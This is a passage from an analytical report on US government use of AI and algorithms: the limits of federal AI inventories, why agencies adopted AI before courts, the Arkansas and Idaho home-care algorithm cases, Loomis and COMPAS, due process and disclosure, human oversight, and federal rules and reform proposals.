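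The 23-fold increase from the 157 uses found in 2019 to 3,611 six years later is a very poor measure of growth, because the two counts were made differently. In 2019 outsiders looked for public evidence of machine learning in core functions, whereas agencies now report on themselves under a broader idea of AI. The Social Security Administration's web page *Super intelligence at Social Security*, which uses "super intelligence" to mean AI, dates the agency's first use to more than 20 years ago, probably including software that the 2019 count would have excluded. One commenter on the Social Security blog complained that the agency's "AI" for tax-withholding forms just looks at which box someone checked and compares a name with a number; if that is right, the 2019 count would have excluded it too.

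Even two consecutive official inventories are hard to compare. Government Executive reports a 105 percent rise from 1,757 uses in 2024. But PYMNTS's *Washington Is Putting AI to Work Across Federal Agencies* and EPIC both put the 2024 total at 2,133, which makes the rise 69 percent. The lower total is probably from an earlier count that did not yet include some agencies.

The reporting rules have also changed. New guidance in 2024 called for more detail, and the Department of Justice's *AI Inventory* describes that year's list as a significant expansion on 2023. Under the Office of Management and Budget's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025), agencies can certify that they use off-the-shelf products in certain common ways without listing each use, unless it is high-impact. Some of the most widespread uses may therefore be missing from the count of 3,611. The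 Defense Department and the intelligence agencies are exempt from that certification.

Agencies also make mistakes in their inventories. GAO, Congress's auditor, reviewed the inventories of 23 civilian agencies and recommended that 15 correct or complete theirs.

Federal use of AI has almost certainly grown since 2020, but the inventories can't show by how much. When FedScoop asked Valerie Wirtschafter of Brookings whether the latest increase came from new uses or better reporting, she answered, "It's probably both and also NASA." The share of uses that are fully deployed may have changed less than the totals suggest, since only a third of those found in 2019 were fully deployed and most of those in the 2025 inventory were still in pilots or earlier stages.

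### Why agencies moved first

Coglianese and Lai argue in *Assessing Automated Administration* that administrators turn to AI because people make mistakes and agencies are short of resources. Courts have the same problems, so these reasons can't explain why agencies adopted AI first. Caseload can't explain it either. Federal agencies decide more cases than all the federal courts combined, but state courts are also very busy and had not adopted machine learning.

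A better explanation is that agencies do many things courts don't. Engstrom and colleagues sort the federal uses into enforcement, research and monitoring, public services, internal management, and adjudication. Only adjudication is a court's main business. Of the ten agencies with the most uses on their list, only Social Security and the patent office mainly decide individual applications, and together they had 13 uses.

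The law also gives agencies wide discretion over whom to investigate, so an agency can send an inspector to a building because a model ranked it highly. A judge, by contrast, has to give the losing side a reason.

Coglianese adds that machine learning needs a repeated task with a well-defined goal and plenty of data. Finding lead pipes fits that description well, but sentencing does not, because people disagree about what a good sentence is. Re and Solow-Niederman argue in *Developing Artificially Intelligent Justice* that people often expect discretionary moral judgment from courts, especially in criminal cases and appeals, and that AI would push courts toward more codified justice. These arguments about how well the technology suits each institution are plausible, but they are not evidence of why particular courts held back.

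The closest thing to such evidence is the history of Social Security's appeals office. Glaze and colleagues credit electronic case files, tightly structured policy and determined managers. When the agency refused the office extra staff, the office's leaders raised productivity from 94 finished cases per person in 2009 to 161 in 2017, and quietly moved some of the freed staff into data work. The office could hire only lawyers, so it looked for lawyers who could also program or do statistics. This suggests that a heavy caseload is not enough without managers who can standardize work and reassign people. But this is one case, told largely by insiders, with no comparable account of a court.

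Differences in public disclosure may also explain part of the gap. Agencies file data-mining reports and testify to Congress, and the count used both as sources. The later requirement to publish inventories applies to executive agencies but not courts.

The gap is much narrower where agency staff do a judge's work. The law protects the independence of Social Security's administrative law judges, and that protection hindered earlier attempts to reduce the wide differences in their award rates. The agency gave them tools that reorder a queue or check a draft, and much of the use is optional. Judges who set bail also have risk scores, which are largely optional too.

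## Legal and policy questions: lawsuits and legal argument

A tool that only reorders a queue gives people little to sue over. People have sued over formulas that helped decide whether someone went to prison or how much home care a disabled person received.

### Whether a machine may decide

Coglianese and Lai argue that American law has no "intrinsic" barrier to agencies using AI, even when software replaces human judgment. Congress may delegate power only if it supplies an "intelligible principle" to guide its use, and the Supreme Court has accepted principles as vague as "public interest, convenience, and necessity". A learning algorithm must be given its goal in mathematical form, so they think it would easily meet this standard. Caputo (2026), in *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement*, notes that in 2025 the Court declined to revive stricter limits on delegation, which fits Coglianese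 and Lai's prediction.

But a precise rule can still be wrong. *The Automated Administrative State* (Calo and Citron, 2020) reports that Colorado's benefits software used more than 900 rules that had never gone through public notice and comment. The software cut off breast cancer patients from Medicaid, the public health insurance for people with low incomes, if they exceeded income and asset limits that no law authorized.

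A dispute in Arkansas shows how courts handle challenges to an agency's use of an algorithm. In January 2016 the Arkansas Department of Human Services began using a method called Resource Utilization Groups to set hours of home care for frail elderly people and adults with physical disabilities. Nurses had previously awarded the hours, but the new method used an algorithm to place each person in a group based on their assessment. The program served about 8,800 people, according to the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette's *Judge* (2018), or about 8,000, according to the Associated Press (2018).

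According to Justia's summary of *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood*, recipients who sued said the switch had cut their hours of care by an average of 43 percent. Calo and Citron describe an amputee who lost hours because he had "no foot problems", and severely disabled people left alone for hours without food, medicine or a toilet.

Seven recipients filed the suit in a county court in January 2017. Within two weeks the court temporarily barred the department from reassessing them and reducing their hours, and the state supreme court upheld that order. In May 2018 Judge Wendell Griffen found that the department's public notice had not explained the nature and significance of the change. He barred the department from using the method on anyone in the program until it adopted the method properly.

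The department then obtained an emergency rule. A week after the ban, Griffen again ordered the department to stop using the algorithm and to explain why he should not hold it in contempt. The Arkansas Democrat-Gazette reports that the state supreme court later overturned a contempt order, over a dissent that accused the department of "running to the legislature". A legislative subcommittee approved the department's rules for the algorithm, although its chairman told recipients that this was not the system legislators wanted.

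Griffen's ruling supports Coglianese on the narrow legal point because it was about notice and left the department free to bring back the same algorithm after announcing it properly. The federal agency that oversees Medicaid also pushed Arkansas toward the algorithm, telling the state that it could not let nurses set the hours at their own discretion, according to the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette.

The department's account of the method doesn't mention machine learning, and sorting people into groups doesn't require it. The abstract of Coglianese and Ben Dor's article names no lawsuits, but Coglianese and Lai cite the article as evidence that people have challenged government algorithms in court. The Arkansas case fits poorly with the article's finding that no decisions were fully automated. Someone still had to assess each recipient, but if no official could change the hours the formula produced,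 the decision about hours was automated.

Idaho's health agency also used software to allocate home care for disabled people on Medicaid. Calo and Citron report that it drastically cut people's hours of care without a meaningful explanation, and they don't suggest that it used machine learning. In *K.W. v. Armstrong* (2016), a federal court held that the tool violated due process, the constitutional right to fair procedure. The decision went further than the Arkansas ruling, because better public notice alone would not have fixed the problem, but it was still a ruling against a particular tool and not against automation in general.

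Legislatures delegate power to agencies because agencies have expertise and can respond flexibly to a complicated world. Calo and Citron's main objection is that automation can undermine this justification. If an agency can't explain or correct its own software, they ask, why shouldn't the legislature just hire the software company? Calo and Citron credit a federal court with stopping the Arkansas system, but the statewide ban came from the county court. In a separate federal case, officials admitted that they didn't know how the system worked.

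This describes Arkansas well, but it is less convincing as a claim about agencies in general. Calo and Citron acknowledge that their argument about federal agencies relies mostly on state lawsuits. They also cite a Stanford and New York University count in which federal agencies had built 84 of 157 AI uses in-house. Social Security's draft-checking tool came from one of the agency's own lawyers, so automation can use an agency's expertise as well as displace it. Calo and Citron want agencies to choose technology that adds to their expertise, and they don't want a ban.

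### What explanation a person is owed

The Supreme Court set out the usual test for fair procedure in *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), a case about disability benefits. A court weighs three things:

1. the person's interest in what the government may take away;
2. the risk of a wrong decision under the current procedure, and how much extra safeguards would reduce it;
3. the government's interest, including the cost and administrative burden of those safeguards.

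In his 2024 Judicature interview, Coglianese argued that the first factor has nothing to do with whether a process uses AI, while the other two would presumably favor AI because it can be more accurate than people and could lower costs. He thinks constitutional values might someday require its use.

His summary leaves out half of the second factor. A court has to compare an automated decision both with a human one and with the same automated decision plus a safeguard, such as a written explanation or a hearing. An algorithm could make fewer mistakes than nurses and still violate due process if a cheap safeguard would catch many of the remaining mistakes.

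In the Arkansas system, the recipients' interest was about as strong as an interest in benefits can be, since some of them couldn't eat or use a toilet without help. The risk of error was high, judging by the amputee's case, and the department had failed to detect errors that the recipients' lawyers found. A notice listing the answers that had reduced the amputee's hours would probably have exposed the "no foot problems" mistake at once. The state also had a real interest in controlling costs and treating similar people alike, and it needed federal approval for its method.

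Citron has argued that the *Mathews* test assumes safeguards are cheap in a single case but expensive across a whole program. With software, a thorough check is expensive at the start but then benefits everyone. Suppose a hearing costs $500 and a full audit of the algorithm costs $200,000. Hearings for all 8,800 people would cost $4.4 million, while the audit would cost about $23 per person. The audit would find a faulty rule but not a wrong answer on one person's form, so the state would need both an audit and some hearings.

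On these facts, the test probably required the department to give each person specific reasons for a cut and a practical way to contest it, but not to have a nurse set everyone's hours. This conclusion comes from applying the test, since Griffen didn't decide the case on this ground.

Coglianese and Lai would ask less of agencies. They think an agency can usually meet its duty to give reasons by explaining in general terms how it designed the algorithm and what data it used, since courts already defer to agencies on complex technical analysis. Such an explanation would help someone criticize the program as a whole, but it would not have told the amputee which answer to dispute.

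Bernard Bell, another scholar of administrative law, is also mainly concerned with opacity. He argues that agencies should judge people individually by criteria they have announced, and that AI threatens this because it can rely on correlations that make no intuitive sense. His objection applies most strongly to machine learning. Arkansas could have published its formula, but publishing a model made up of hundreds of decision trees wouldn't by itself give anyone a usable reason for a decision.

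Coglianese replies that people are black boxes too, because an official's stated reasons may not be the real ones. He is right, but even an incomplete reason gives the person something to rebut, and a lawyer can question the nurse who gave it.

### What the government must disclose

The best-known American case on secret algorithms is the Supreme Court of Wisconsin's *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016). Prosecutors said Loomis drove the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied involvement but pleaded guilty to the lesser charges of trying to flee a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. Prosecutors dropped the other charges, but the plea agreement let the judge consider them at sentencing.

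The judge received a background report with scores from COMPAS, the commercial risk tool. Loomis scored high on all three scales, for pretrial, general and violent reoffending. The report included a warning that the scores were not meant to determine how severe a sentence should be or whether someone goes to prison. The prosecutor nevertheless cited them as factors in "determining the appropriate sentence". The judge ruled out probation because of the seriousness of the crime, Loomis's history under supervision and the risk scores. He imposed six years in prison followed by five years of supervision.

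Loomis asked for a new sentencing hearing. He argued that he couldn't check the score's accuracy because Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, treated the formula as a trade secret. He also argued that the score denied him an individualized sentence because it described groups, and that it took gender into account.

The court rejected all three arguments without a dissent. On secrecy, it said Loomis had seen the same report as the judge and could check the 21 questions and answers about his record, such as his 12 past arrests. He could also argue that other information showed the scores were wrong. On individual sentencing, it said a score could help as one factor among several. The sentencing judge had later said he would have imposed the same sentence without COMPAS, and Loomis's lawyer conceded that he would not have challenged that sentence if the judge had never mentioned the tool.

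The court did limit how judges can use the scores. They may not use COMPAS to decide whether to imprison someone or how severe a sentence should be, and it may not be the deciding factor in whether a person can safely stay in the community. They must also give independent reasons for the sentence. Background reports with COMPAS scores must now warn judges that:

- the company has kept its method secret;
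- the scores identify high-risk groups, not high-risk individuals;
- some studies suggest that the tool disproportionately rates minority offenders as high risk;
- no one has validated it on Wisconsin's population, and such tools need constant monitoring;
- its developer did not design it for sentencing.

These limits are hard to reconcile with what happened to Loomis. The judge cited his risk score while ruling out probation, which comes very close to using it to decide on prison. The court relied heavily on the judge's later assurance that the score had made no difference, but judges may well be sincere about this and still not know what influenced them.

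In separate opinions, Chief Justice Roggensack stressed that judges may consider COMPAS but not rely on it, and Justice Abrahamson wrote that the court's lack of understanding of COMPAS had been "a significant problem". The justices had repeatedly asked both sides how it worked and got few answers, yet the court had refused Northpointe's request to file a brief explaining it.

Coglianese defends the result in Judicature. He says due process is a balancing test that leaves room for new procedures as long as the government gives fundamental information about how it decides. He adds that a human judge still made the decision. The secrecy, in his view, came from the vendor's claim of ownership, not from machine learning, so courts can prevent it by requiring transparency and adequate testing when they buy a tool.

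Paul Grimm, a retired federal judge, and Maura Grossman, a computer scientist and lawyer, disagree in the same interview. They argue that a judge can't know how much weight a score deserves if the defendant can't test it. Calling the score only one factor doesn't solve this, because the judge still has to decide how much it should count. They would let the defense examine the software under a court order that protects the company's secrets.

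Grimm and Grossman have the better argument on this point. Loomis could check that the report listed 12 arrests, but he couldn't find out whether they added a little to his score or a lot. The warnings don't help much either, because a judge who reads them knows to be careful but not whether to discount the score by a tenth or ignore it. The research the court cited was mixed. A 2007 report for California found no sound evidence that COMPAS predicted reoffending among the state's prisoners, while a 2010 study there called it reliable, though its violence scale fell short of the usual standard.

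The two sides are closer on policy than on *Loomis* itself. Coglianese says judges should use risk tools only if they have been validated and are sufficiently transparent. COMPAS met neither condition in Wisconsin, so he seems to be defending the ruling more as a statement of current law than as a model of good practice. Better contracts would help only future defendants, but a protective order could help someone already sentenced using a secret tool.

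Wisconsin may not have needed a secret formula. Abrahamson cites a study in which a model using only four facts (gender, age, age at first arrest and number of prior arrests) did as well as COMPAS.

The Freedom of Information Act requires federal agencies to disclose many records but exempts trade secrets and some law enforcement methods. Coglianese and Lai expect some automated systems to fall under these exemptions. A fraud-detection model might reasonably qualify, since people could use its details to avoid getting caught. That reason is much weaker for a formula that sets hours of care.

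### When a biased result breaks the law

An unequal result usually isn't enough to prove a violation of the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection. Coglianese and Lai explain that plaintiffs generally have to show intent or real reliance on a trait such as race, which will be difficult when all they have is an algorithm's output. Machine learning makes this harder because nobody can easily say how much any one variable mattered. This opacity can therefore help the government in court, a problem for anyone who hopes algorithms will expose bias.

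The *Loomis* court cited an analysis of about 10,000 defendants in Broward County, Florida, by the news organization ProPublica. ProPublica found that COMPAS wrongly rated Black defendants as higher risk far more often than it did white defendants. Northpointe disputed the analysis. Different rearrest rates alone can produce this pattern, so the finding is a good reason to investigate but doesn't establish intent.

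In *Loomis*, the court accepted COMPAS's use of gender because it made the scores more accurate, and found no proof that the judge had relied on gender in choosing the sentence. But Loomis had not brought an equal protection claim. In *Craig v. Boren* (1976), the US Supreme Court struck down, on equal protection grounds, an Oklahoma law that let women buy weak beer at 18 but made men wait until 21, despite statistics about young men's drinking. An equal protection claim against COMPAS would therefore have been harder to dismiss.

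The two sides disagreed about how COMPAS used gender. Loomis said it treated gender as a risk factor, which would presumably raise a man's score. The state said COMPAS compared each person with others of the same gender. Because men reoffend more on average, that could make a man look less risky than he would in a mixed group. The court approved the use of gender without knowing which description was right.

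Coglianese is optimistic that AI will reduce bias overall. Using it means collecting data that can reveal unfair patterns, and he thinks correcting a formula will be easier than correcting the implicit biases of many people. This is plausible where outsiders can examine the tool, but keeping the formula secret removes much of that advantage.

### Whether human oversight helps

The *Loomis* court relied on the judge to correct the tool, and many governments take the same approach. *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2022) examines 41 policy documents from around the world. Twenty restrict decisions made "solely" by machine, 14 emphasize human discretion, and seven call for "meaningful" human involvement, a term that none of them defines precisely.

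Green argues that people mostly can't do what these policies ask. They may defer to a computer's mistakes and overrule its correct answers. Police in London thought a facial recognition system's matches were correct about three times as often as they were. American judges regularly depart from risk scores, but often to jail people the tool would release. An official who approves the result can also take the blame for a bad tool, while the agency and vendor avoid it.

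Some of the evidence is less bleak. Green himself cites a study of a child-welfare tool in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where staff overrode many of the algorithm's errors, and some bail judges improve on their tools' recommendations. Oversight seems to work better when people have useful information that the software lacks, which is a reason to test oversight in each setting before relying on it.

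Green would move the main check earlier, before an agency starts using a tool. The agency would have to justify the tool in writing, with evidence that it improves decisions and that any planned oversight works, and the justification would have to pass a public review. This approach would have suited the Arkansas case, where the damage came from a flawed system rather than one careless official.

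Coglianese again answers critics of automation by comparing it with the people it would replace. He and Lai say an agency needs a clear goal, adequate resources, and plenty of data that fit the people affected. They say it should then ask whether the new system would do better than the current one.

This is the right way to choose between two systems, but it needs evidence that agencies often lack. Arkansas had no published comparison showing that its formula judged needs better than nurses did. Average accuracy also isn't the only thing that matters, because a mistake in a shared formula affects everyone with the same circumstances until someone fixes it, while a nurse's mistake affects only that nurse's patients. Coglianese and Lai point out that the formula's mistake may also be easier to fix. Their claim that the law permits "responsible" automation is hard to test if every failure counts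 as irresponsible.

### Federal rules and a proposal for reform

The main federal rules on agencies' use of AI in late 2026 are in M-25-21, a memorandum that the White House budget office issued in April 2025. It directs agencies to adopt AI faster. For "high-impact" uses, broadly those that are a principal basis for decisions with serious effects on people's rights or safety, agencies must also test the tools before use, assess their likely effects, monitor them, provide human oversight and offer people a way to appeal. A companion memorandum on buying AI directs agencies to address data and intellectual property rights in their contracts, much as Coglianese recommends. The Privacy Act of 1974 still limits how agencies handle personal information, and the E-Government Act of 2002 still requires them to assess the privacy effects of new technology.

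The two memorandums cover federal agencies, so they would not have applied to the state agencies in Arkansas and Idaho or to the court that sentenced Loomis.

Caputo proposes three changes to administrative law. Agencies would keep a file on each AI system, covering its purpose, testing, monitoring and versions, as part of the record that courts review. Agencies would also have to hold a new public process if a significant change to a model amounted to changing the rule that the model applies. Courts would defer to agencies because they had audited their systems against set standards, not because of their general expertise.

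The second idea resembles what Griffen did when he treated a new way of calculating hours as a change that required public notice. The third depends heavily on who sets the standards and who does the audits, and it can't replace individual appeals. If an audit found that Arkansas's formula was right 98 percent of the time, about 176 of the 8,800 people in the program would still have the wrong number of hours.
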